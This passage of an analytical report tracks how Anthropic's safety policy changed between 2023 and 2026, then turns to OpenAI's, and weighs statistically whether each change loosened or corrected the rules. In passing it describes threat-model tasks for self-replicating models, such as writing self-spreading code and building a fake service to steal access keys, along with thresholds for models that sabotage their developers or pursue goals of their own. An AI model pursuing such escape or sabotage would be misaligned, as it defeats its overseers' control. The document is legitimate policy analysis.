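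| Tightened | Anthropic must mark where it has removed material from a public Risk Report (3.4) |

To tell whether a change is a relaxation or a correction, the observer should consider not only its type but also what the old text would have required of the company's newest model. If the new text requires the same, the change has had no effect so far. If the old text would have held the model back, the change is a relaxation unless the company gave evidence that the risk was lower.

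The promise about the next safety level changed in several of these ways. In October 2024 Anthropic redefined a term, dropped a required set of tests, and removed a consequence, the requirement to stop training until the tests existed. In March 2025 it replaced the fixed duty to add ASL-4 thresholds with a duty to review its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the March version also tightened the policy. Anthropic added a second weapons threshold, for models that could greatly strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and divided its threshold for automated AI research into two levels. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing any model that reached it.

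The new text applied less than two months later to Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards. The 2023 text would have required Anthropic to define the ASL-4 warning-sign tests before training continued past the point at which the model triggered the ASL-3 tests. Opus 4 would probably have triggered the ASL-3 tests, because Anthropic had designed them to trigger below the level that worried it. This isn't certain, because Anthropic never concluded that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The 2025 text required Anthropic to have the higher thresholds in its policy and check the model against them before release.

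Anthropic did carry out that check. Its *System card* (2025) describes biological threats at the ASL-4 level and a trial in which experts probed the model for such abilities. The August addendum on the next model, Claude Opus 4.1, includes a section of "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations", which suggests that the practice continued. So the tests existed by the time of release. But Anthropic had promised in 2023 that they would exist before training continued, and version 2.1 did not require it to show that they did.

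Anthropic said it dropped the promise because thresholds do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so the old approach would have added "unnecessary complexity". This reason has some merit. In version 2.1, the lower threshold for automated research was labelled AI R&D-4 but required ASL-3 security, while the weapons threshold labelled CBRN-4 was expected to need ASL-4. However, the same version paired a lower threshold with a higher one in each field, so Anthropic could have promised to write the tests for the higher threshold before training a model that reached the lower one. The complexity of the levels is a reason to reword the promise, but it doesn't explain why the deadline moved.

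Anthropic had a better reason for taking the tests out of the policy. In October 2024 it explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that fixed tests might miss new risks, so removing them looks like a correction. But the later deadline looks like a relaxation, because it allowed training that the old text would have delayed and Anthropic offered no evidence that such training had become less risky. The later deadline mattered less in practice if Anthropic had its ASL-4 tests before the critical stage of training, because it would then have kept the old promise in substance.

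### How quiet was it?

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reported the change in his newsletter Obsolete on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, he argued that the company had released an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4, which it had promised to do. An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely included this reply but noted that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations, which the current policy did not set out.

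The two sides were partly talking about different promises. Anthropic had defined the higher thresholds but had not set out the tests for them in its policy. It had barely described the ASL-4 safeguards, which it planned to explain in a future update. An observer who recorded the thresholds, tests and safeguards in separate rows would have seen that "Anthropic has defined ASL-4" and "Anthropic has not defined ASL-4" were both too broad.

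Lovely also clarified that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the removal, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it. In the changelog at the back of version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment and gave its reason. But its website summary described the same version as "minor updates clarifying" which thresholds would need stronger safeguards. The summary mentioned the new commitment to review thresholds but not the old one it replaced, so someone who read only the summary would have concluded that Anthropic had added a promise.

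That makes the March 2025 step only a mildly quiet change. Anthropic did not conceal it, since the document included a clear statement of what had been removed. The October 2024 step was quieter. In that version, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in its changelog, but its list of the "most notable changes" did not mention that the deadline for the next level's tests had moved from training to release.

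An observer can record the most prominent place where the company disclosed each change: an announcement, the website summary, the changelog, or only the new text. This avoids arguments over how to describe the disclosure. The March 2025 entry for the dropped promise would be "changelog", and the October 2024 entry for the moved deadline would be "new text only".

### Counting the directions

With enough changes on record, the observer can ask whether they lean one way. Suppose that a framework has changed ten times and that nine of the changes loosened it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, and none influenced another, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences. Ten of them contain exactly nine loosening changes, because the single tightening change could come in any of ten positions, and one sequence contains ten loosening changes. The chance of nine or more is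 therefore

(10 + 1) / 1,024 = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1.1 percent.

Statisticians call this a sign test. A result of 1.1 percent is a good reason to doubt that loosening and tightening were equally likely. It is much weaker evidence that commercial pressure was the cause, because companies revising their criteria in good faith could also loosen them more often than they tighten them.

Anthropic's first policy shows how. The company deliberately set its tests to go off early. It aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, wider than the fourfold gap between rounds of testing, so that a model could not pass the dangerous level between two rounds. If a test turned out to be too cautious, the policy allowed Anthropic to write a new one. A company that starts with wide margins will mostly discover that they were wider than necessary. If three-quarters of its honest corrections loosen the rules, the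 chance of at least nine in ten is

10 × 0.75⁹ × 0.25 + 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 24 percent,

which is unremarkable. The opposite is possible as well. If stronger models mainly revealed dangers that nobody had thought of, honest corrections would mostly tighten the rules, and nine loosening changes would be more suspicious than the figure of 1.1 percent suggests.

The test also misses many companies that loosen their rules because of competition. Suppose a company has no such excuse, but competition makes each of its rule changes 75 percent likely to be a loosening. It too has a 24 percent chance of producing nine or more loosening changes out of ten, so an observer who waited for that result would miss about three-quarters of such companies. The count also cannot distinguish this company from the cautious one, since both produce the same pattern.

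If one decision leads to five edits, they should count as one change, because they are not independent. If an observer checks twelve companies' frameworks, each with ten changes that are equally likely to loosen or tighten it, there is about a 12 percent chance that at least one framework will have nine or more loosening changes. The test also ignores the size of changes, so nine small improvements in reporting would outweigh the removal of a pause commitment. The observer should therefore report the most consequential changes separately from the count.

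### Combining the signs for one change

An observer can use odds to combine several signs about a single change. The odds compare two explanations, that pressure drove the change or that the company was correcting a mistake. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it would appear with changes made under pressure than with corrections. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratios gives the final odds.

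Suppose that the observer starts with even odds and assumes the following ratios:

| Sign | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The change loosens the rule | 2 |
| A model was close to the threshold | 3 |
| The company called the change a clarification | 2 |
| The same update contained a compensating tightening | 0.5 |

The final odds are then

1 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 6,

or 6 to 1 in favour of pressure, a probability of about 86 percent. The ratios are illustrative guesses, and so is the starting point. An observer who began with odds of 1 to 4 would end at 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent.

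All four signs were present in Anthropic's update of March 2025. It moved the company further from the 2023 promise, it came shortly before the first ASL-3 release, Anthropic described it as clarifying, and it included new thresholds. Multiplying the ratios for these signs gives 6 to 1, but that is too high even if every ratio is right. Multiplying is valid only if, under each explanation, one sign does not make another more likely, and the signs tend to occur together for innocent reasons. Companies learn most about a threshold as models approach it, so honest corrections made then may loosen the rule more often than earlier ones.

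Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that 80 of 100 changes made under pressure loosen a rule and 60 happen when a model is near the threshold, while 40 of 100 corrections loosen a rule and 20 happen near the threshold. These figures give the ratios of 2 and 3 used above. If the two signs were unrelated within each group, both would be present in 48 of the changes made under pressure and 8 of the corrections, a combined ratio of 6. Now suppose that 16 of the 20 corrections near the threshold loosen the rule, because people noticed it was too cautious as the model approached. The combined ratio drops to 48/16 = 3, and the final odds drop from 6:1 to 3:1. Even if all 60 near-threshold changes made under pressure loosened the rule, the combined ratio would be only 60/16 = 3.75.

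Dates can lower the odds further. Anthropic moved the deadline in October 2024, about seven months before it released Claude Opus 4, and described the new version as a more flexible approach rather than a clarification. An observer applying the calculation to the October change would have to use a smaller ratio for timing and drop the ratio for the label. This is one reason to trace a promise through every version before judging the company's motives.

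### False alarms and missed cases

If the odds are 3 to 1, an observer who accuses companies of giving in to pressure will be wrong one time in four. Those odds justify asking a company for its evidence, but not announcing its motive. False accusations are unfair, and a company that expects critics to treat every loosening as a betrayal also has a reason to make vaguer promises, which would leave outsiders with less to check. Lovely himself wrote that updating a framework in response to new information is reasonable, and asked for a clear distinction between clarifying details and "reneging on an earlier commitment".

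Many false alarms come from simple mistakes. A promise that seems to have disappeared may have moved to another document, as with Anthropic's separate policy on reporting breaches of its framework. Observers may also see what they expect to see. To guard against this, two people can classify the changes separately, with the company's name and the dates removed, and then compare results. Cases they disagree on should have their own category, because forcing them into "relaxation" or "correction" would make the count look more certain than it is.

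Missed cases are harder to prevent because some criteria are confidential. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic said it kept a confidential list of the specific weapons capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and an industry body, but not with the public. If Anthropic shortened that list, it would loosen its weapons threshold in practice without changing the published policy.

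A full rewrite can make dropped promises hard to notice. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation, but does not list the individual changes. The observer has to start from the old document and look for each recorded promise in the new one, because a reader who starts from the new text has no reason to look for a promise that is no longer there.

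## Comparing versions: Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has had a public safety framework for longer than any other AI company. It made its largest changes in two full rewrites, version 2.0 in October 2024 and version 3.0 in February 2026. Both rewrites added some rules and loosened others, so an observer has to trace the first policy's main promises through the later versions.

### What Anthropic promised about stopping

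Anthropic's central promise in its first policy, printed in bold, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Two less prominent passages limited the reasons Anthropic could give for not pausing. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure a model's danger against a world without other companies' advanced AI. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", it wrote, because the opposite rule could start a race to the bottom. In a passage on amendments, it expected most updates "to be incremental", such as adding a safety level or slightly changing the tests. It could imagine "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state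 building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then consult governments and, as far as possible, explain its case to the public.

### The rewrite of October 2024

Anthropic acknowledged that version 2.0 was a major revision, calling it "a significantly updated version" of the policy in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. It gave reasons for the main changes in its changelog.

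One change concerned models that might copy themselves and survive on the internet without human help. In 2023 Anthropic listed five sample tasks that were simpler steps towards that ability. One was to write a program that would spread itself across poorly protected computers, and another was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. Each task would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If it passed half the tasks, meaning three of the five, Anthropic had to stop training until it had put ASL-3 security in place or established that the tests were too cautious.

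In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which a model reached when it could do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks unaided. Anthropic would then run further tests and specify its safeguards in more detail. It would only "aim" to have security at or near the ASL-3 standard by that point. Anthropic could therefore continue training a model that it would have had to stop training under the old text.

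Anthropic explained that the original threshold had been a stopgap while it learned more about the danger, and that it no longer believed these abilities called for ASL-3. The 2023 text partly supports this, since Anthropic wrote in it that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to survive on its own in the real world and that it wanted the extra security mainly in case someone stole the model. But Anthropic cited no new test results in the changelog, so outsiders had to trust its new judgement. The same version added a threshold for models that could automate AI research, with ASL-3 security as the minimum, which partly made up for the loss.

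Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Under version 1.0, a model could stay at its existing safety level until it set off a test. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to write a case that the model was far enough below each threshold, and to act as though the model had crossed it if the case failed. The case had four parts:

- an account of the likeliest ways an attacker could use the model
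- tests of whether the model had the necessary skills
- evidence that well-equipped researchers could not coax better results out of it
- an informal forecast of how much it would improve before the next round of tests

This change made the policy stricter by putting the burden of proof on the company, which is why Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its new model needed them. It also made the policy looser, because a written case is harder for outsiders to check than a score, and the two executives who judged each case had to inform the board before release but did not need its approval.

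The other two changes affected how far a model could advance between tests. Anthropic doubled the interval between full rounds from three months to six, and it dropped the sixfold safety margin, or buffer, that had gone with its fourfold compute trigger. Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous, b the buffer, and r the growth between two rounds of tests. The tests go off at D / b. In the worst case, a model falls just short of that point in one round and then grows by a factor of r before the next, which brings it to

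r × D / b.

With r = 4 and b = 6, the model reaches two-thirds of the dangerous level, D, before Anthropic tests it again. If the true buffer were only 3, the model would reach 4/3 of D. Anthropic could then restore the original two-thirds margin by testing twice as often, at every doubling of effective compute.

Anthropic removed the buffer because the science of testing was too immature to establish how large a margin a given test provided. Dropping the number was right, because a company should not claim a margin it cannot measure. But an unknown margin is also a reason to test more often. In 2023 Anthropic itself had suggested testing more dangerous models at every doubling. In 2024 it kept the fourfold rule, lengthened the calendar interval, and relied on informal forecasts to cover the gap, though it allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to hold training below a fourfold increase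 when a model was just under a threshold.

### Loosening a rule after missing it

When Anthropic replaced version 1.0, it published a list of four ways it had not followed that version to the letter. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced the sample tasks for self-replication without amending the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required. Some tests had left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as asking it to reason step by step. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

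Anthropic addressed three of the four by changing the rule. It lengthened the interval, removed the ambiguity about the tasks, and noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict buffers with confidence. It addressed the missing techniques by changing its practice instead, keeping track of such gaps so that it could avoid them.

A missed requirement shows that a company's practice doesn't match its rule, but not which of them should change. Anthropic missed its three-month interval by three days, or about 3 percent, and a limit of 100 days would have covered the delay. Anthropic doubled the interval instead, so the delay alone cannot justify the new rule. Anthropic also argued that frequent deadlines crowded out careful testing, which would have applied equally to rounds that finished on time. That makes it more plausible that the company would have changed the interval even if it had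 never missed a deadline.

The buffer rule is a clearer case for rewriting because nobody knew how to measure the buffer, so extra effort would not have let Anthropic comply. Anthropic said the risk was small for the time being because abilities were improving smoothly as models grew, but that numerical predictions might become necessary later. An observer could record those predictions as an unfinished task and check whether Anthropic had returned to it.

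Loosening rules after missing them also makes later failures harder to see. Outsiders can count the days between two rounds of tests, but they can't easily tell whether an informal forecast met its standard. A company that removed every rule it broke would improve its compliance record without changing its behaviour. However, outsiders would probably never have learned about the missing buffer if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it voluntarily.

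### What became of the pause in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0. It separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended to the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

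Anthropic had already softened its language about pausing in 2024. It kept the duty to pause, but removed the mention of its finances from that passage and promised instead to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. It also wrote that its strongest restrictions "should rarely be necessary". Version 3.0 required Anthropic to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too, and by July it had written in the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It had always been free to do so, so this wording states an intention but adds no duty.

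The strictest safeguards moved into the recommendations, as a comparison of the two lists shows.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of rivals | What it recommends to the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
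| Help expert-backed teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply safeguards of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against state-backed theft |
| Sabotage the work of an organisation that relies on it, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the model's abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
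| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, study the model's behaviour, improve internal attack tests, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that covers users backed by leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and the model's own goals |

The last row shows the largest change. In 2024, Anthropic expected that a model able to automate AI research would require protection against theft by states. Under version 3.0, that protection is now a recommendation, though Anthropic plans projects that might lead to it.

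Anthropic also removed a lower threshold for automated research, which a model crossed if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The threshold had required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later without the threshold or its requirement.

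That timing fits the idea that companies drop a rule when it is about to constrain them. However, Anthropic had promised in late 2025 to write sabotage risk reports for stronger models without waiting for the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the same day. So it did much of the work the old rule would have required, but removed the requirement to do it. Williams and Freund note that the new policy still recommends a strong argument at the higher threshold, and that Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. They also found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explanation.

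### Risk Reports, the roadmap and external review

In version 3.0, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released, and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks, such as one that carries out large-scale research without human direction. The report must describe the threats, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it.

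Williams and Freund welcomed the reports, especially because a model can be dangerous inside a company before anyone outside can use it. The reports may also be more candid than assessments under the old policy, because a high-risk finding no longer automatically triggers consequences that staff might want to avoid. But this also means Anthropic can publish an alarming finding and carry on.

The second addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, policy, and keeping models' behaviour in line with what Anthropic intends. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promised to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it had missed it. It also keeps old roadmaps online, so outsiders can compare them. On 2 April 2026, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals by launching its ambitious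 security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Starting a project is a modest achievement, and the later goals will be a better test of whether the roadmap pushes the company to do difficult things.

External review was the third addition. Anthropic must commission one when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They see nearly the whole report and publish their conclusions. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days but does not have to wait for them before making its decision. In February it said its models did not yet require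 a review, though it was already running pilots. Williams and Freund considered the threshold very high and wrote that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework" until reviews became normal.

### Who reads and checks the reports

In version 3.2, released in April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of these reports even when the policy did not require one. Anthropic also had to brief the Trust regularly and get its approval for the choice of reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the Trust on that choice. These changes made the policy stricter because Anthropic could no longer choose its reviewers alone, though how much stricter depends on how willing the Trust is to use its powers.

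By contrast, a smaller change loosened the policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic had promised that "separate internal reviewers" would look for weaknesses in each draft report. By July it promised only to seek comprehensive feedback inside the company, without requiring reviewers separate from the drafters. It probably made this change in version 3.1, whose changelog mentions a revision to how Anthropic uses internal feedback. The summary on Anthropic's website described two clarifications and some smaller edits but did not mention feedback.

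In February 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. In July, version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees, with the rest of the cleared staff receiving minimally redacted versions. Anthropic explained that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew.

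That is a reasonable security concern, but cleared staff had a specific role in the policy. Anthropic's leaders and the Trust decide whether a public report leaves out so much that it needs an external review, and Anthropic had pointed out that many employees would see the full text and could object if they disagreed. A minimum of 200 readers also becomes a smaller share of the staff as the company grows. To use hypothetical figures, 200 would be one in ten if 2,000 people had regular clearance, but one in 25 if 5,000 did.

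The July rule still gave staff more access than they had in 2024. Under version 2.0, cleared staff received summaries of the company's assessments, and only some employees saw minimally redacted versions. The July rule is therefore looser than February's but tighter than October 2024's, so a record of changes has to name its baseline version.

Version 3.4 also changed the rules for Risk Reports in two other ways. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in the public version and try to explain each one briefly. A report may also describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would let it write more thorough reports without last-minute additions. If the next report takes the full six months, a model released just after the cut-off might not be covered by a full Risk Report until about seven months after its release. Anthropic still has to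 publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Most of the public argument about version 3.0 was about the old commitments to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken important promises that people had relied on. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described the commitments as "implied", a word that critics dispute. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

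The 2023 text supports the critics. Anthropic used the word "commit" in the bold sentence about pausing, and it repeated the point to a government audience in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies. There it wrote that it was "unilaterally adopting" its policy and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part. In version 3.0, Anthropic conceded that the previous policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

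That concession is too broad for the version that the new policy replaced. Williams and Freund point to a clause from October 2024 under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The promise was therefore nearly unconditional in 2023, with an exception for an extreme emergency, but became conditional in late 2024. Mowshowitz replies that the clause applied only if a rival reached the threshold first, whereas Anthropic can now reach one first and continue. He is right about the old clause, but the new policy still requires Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate research.

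Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the board approved version 3.0 before the new rules took effect, as the amendment procedure required. But in 2023 Anthropic had also told readers what sort of revisions to expect. Removing the main promise was not incremental, and Anthropic did not claim that the kind of emergency it had described had occurred. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". Kaplan defended continuing when others were going ahead and Anthropic was "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". The 2023 footnote had ruled out that kind of comparison with rivals.

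Anthropic wrote in that policy only that it "expect[ed]" most updates to be incremental, which allowed for exceptions. A careful reader could have concluded that the board might one day remove the promise, but would have had little reason to think it would do so because of competition alone.

Anthropic's staff also encouraged people to read the policy as binding. Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, who told a critic that the conditions for pausing "are very clear" and pointed to the bold sentence. Hubinger later said he had meant that the policy stated its limits clearly, not that those limits could never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to a mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. This is one person's memory of private conversations,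 but Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, partly supported it. He wrote that the first policy and many employees had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than now made sense, and that this deserved criticism. He also agreed that the policy had played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

Thomas added that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Anthropic published two further versions that spring, and the second still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards. Companies discuss many ideas they never adopt, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved this one only shortly before publication. Still, for about a year Anthropic gave outsiders no sign that its central promise was under review.

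On this evidence, Anthropic followed its own rules for amending the policy but also went back on something it had led people to rely on. Both can be true because changing a promise through an agreed procedure can still harm people who acted on the promise.

### Was it right to drop the pause?

Mowshowitz and Habryka both preferred an open reversal to a quiet breach, and neither thinks Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims. Their disagreement with Karnofsky over the decision is narrower than many headlines suggested. They want Anthropic to lose some trust for having made the promise, and Mowshowitz objects when the company calls its new plans "commitments".

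Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests could not show clearly whether models had become dangerous, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and no company could meet the highest safety levels alone. It considered defining those levels so that they would be easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. To support the third reason, it cited a finding by the research institute RAND that RAND's highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. But according to Williams and Freund, the next level in Anthropic's old policy corresponded to SL4, one step lower, which would protect a model against theft by states. The RAND finding is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic could have reached that level, or at what cost.

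Karnofsky thinks a company might be right to pause alone in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone could define those circumstances well enough years ahead to promise a pause. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a lone pause to look alarmist and to help Anthropic's rivals raise money and hire. Mowshowitz replies that any company that dislikes being bound could cite the same uncertainty. He also argues that Anthropic's leaders had done little to build the political support they regretted lacking. Williams and Freund make the milder argument that a company that sees a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and they acknowledge that Anthropic appeared to be taking some steps in that direction.

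Williams and Freund first viewed version 3.0 negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. That matters to anyone worried about the models of early 2026, but it does not answer the main criticism, because the promise to pause concerned stronger future models. Williams and Freund accept this. In their account, Anthropic used to plan strict safeguards for future models and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now plans weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They think this change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they worry less than other critics because they had never expected it to pause.

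They considered this more honest than keeping the promise and invoking the exception for careless rivals. They argued that relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. That temptation remains under version 3.0, because Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers. The policy now requires Anthropic to explain the comparison and, when the argument plays a major role, to get approval from the board and the Trust.

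Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern in remarks to *TIME* that Mowshowitz quotes. He liked the emphasis on public reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold creates such a moment, even if it is set in slightly the wrong place. But Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests shows how hard it can be to tell when a threshold has been crossed.

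Ending the pause commitment relaxed the policy, because Anthropic can now train and release models that the old text would have required it to hold back. The company argued that pausing would do little good, but it offered no evidence that those models would be less dangerous. The decision may still have been right. If a pause would only have let less careful companies take the lead, the promise offered less protection than it seemed to. The best evidence will come when a Risk Report shows a high risk and outsiders can see whether Anthropic delays the model. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes an extended pause that seriously harms its own interests.

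### The changes by type and direction

The table below lists the main changes, leaving out later revisions to particular thresholds and security standards. "Looser" and "stricter" compare each version with the one before it. Nine changes loosened the policy, eight tightened it, and two did both. If each of the 17 changes that went in only one direction had been equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy, there would be exactly a 50 percent chance that at least nine loosened it, so the count alone shows no tendency.

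Of the 17 changes, seven concern when Anthropic has to test its models, strengthen its safeguards or stop, and six of those loosened the policy. The other ten concern reporting, planning and review, and seven of those tightened it. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy, at least six of seven would loosen it about 6 percent of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because several changes came from the same rewrite and the grouping was made after the results were known. Still, the pattern matches Anthropic's own description of version 3.0 as giving up promises it might not be able to keep and offering more information about its risks.

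| Version | Change | Type | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | The self-replication threshold became a checkpoint | Automatic trigger turned into a review | Looser |
| 2.0 | A written case replaced tests specified in advance | Test dropped, burden of proof moved to Anthropic | Both |
| 2.0 | The interval between full rounds of tests grew from three months to six | Level moved | Looser |
| 2.0 | Informal forecasts replaced the sixfold buffer | Safety margin dropped | Looser |
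| 2.0 | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them | Exception added | Looser |
| 2.0 | Automated AI research gained its own threshold | Threshold added | Stricter |
| 2.0 | Anthropic had to write reports on abilities and safeguards | Reporting duty added | Stricter |
| 2.1 | New thresholds arrived, and the promise to define the next level's tests ended | Threshold added, consequence removed | Both |
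| 3.0 | The pause commitment ended, and security against state-backed theft became a recommendation | Consequence removed | Looser |
| 3.0 | The lower threshold for automated research disappeared, along with the case it required | Threshold removed | Looser |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports began, covering some internal models | Reporting duty added | Stricter |
| 3.0 | Anthropic had to publish a roadmap of non-binding goals | Planning duty added | Stricter |
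| 3.0 | Some Risk Reports required external review | Review added | Stricter |
| 3.0 | All staff with regular clearance could read unredacted reports | Access widened | Stricter |
| 3.1 | Internal reviewers no longer had to be separate | Requirement dropped | Looser |
| 3.2 | The Trust could request reviews and had to approve the reviewers | Decision-maker changed | Stricter |
| 3.4 | Only 200 employees had to receive unredacted reports | Access narrowed | Looser |
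| 3.4 | Risk Reports could describe models as they stood up to 30 days earlier | Level moved | Looser |
| 3.4 | Anthropic had to disclose each redaction in a public report | Reporting duty added | Stricter |

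## Criteria that depend on competitors: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception to its framework for cases where a competitor is careless, and OpenAI did the same six months later. Google DeepMind and Meta have also let other companies' models influence what their own frameworks require. How much these clauses can loosen a criterion depends on their wording, especially on who has to prove what about the competitor.

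These clauses rest on the difference between absolute and marginal risk. A model's absolute risk is the harm it could contribute to, whatever other models exist. Its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what rivals' models already make possible. Suppose that a careless company's model would help 60 out of 100 would-be attackers, and a careful company's model would help 10. If those 10 are all among the 60, the careful company's marginal risk is zero. If success with one model has no bearing on success with the other, the two models together help

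100 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 64

attackers, so the careful company adds four. Its absolute risk is 10 either way.

### How OpenAI changed its limits in 2025

In December 2023, OpenAI promised to grade each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would grade the model once without safeguards and again with them. Regardless of what competitors did, it would release the model only if the second grade was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that grade was high or lower.

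OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four grades with two thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability creates a danger without precedent, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, *Fortune*, 2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models if it took precautions. The change was smaller than that suggests, because the old limit applied to a model's risk rating after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model that was high-risk without safeguards if they reduced its risk to medium.

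OpenAI made a larger change to how it judged its safeguards. In 2023 it planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, but in 2025 it called that approach "flawed" and promised to assess each safeguard separately. This looks like a correction, since a model that refuses every test question may still answer once someone finds a way around the refusals. But the medium grade had also set a fixed limit, and OpenAI's leadership now decides what counts as sufficient, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group.

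OpenAI loosened some procedures as well. It had promised independent audits of its test results, but now promised outside testing only when it thought a release warranted it and testers were available. It also gave less priority to its yearly safety drills. It made other parts stricter. It gave AI self-improvement its own category, listed the security controls that a High model needs, and required safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity capability.

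### The exception for careless rivals

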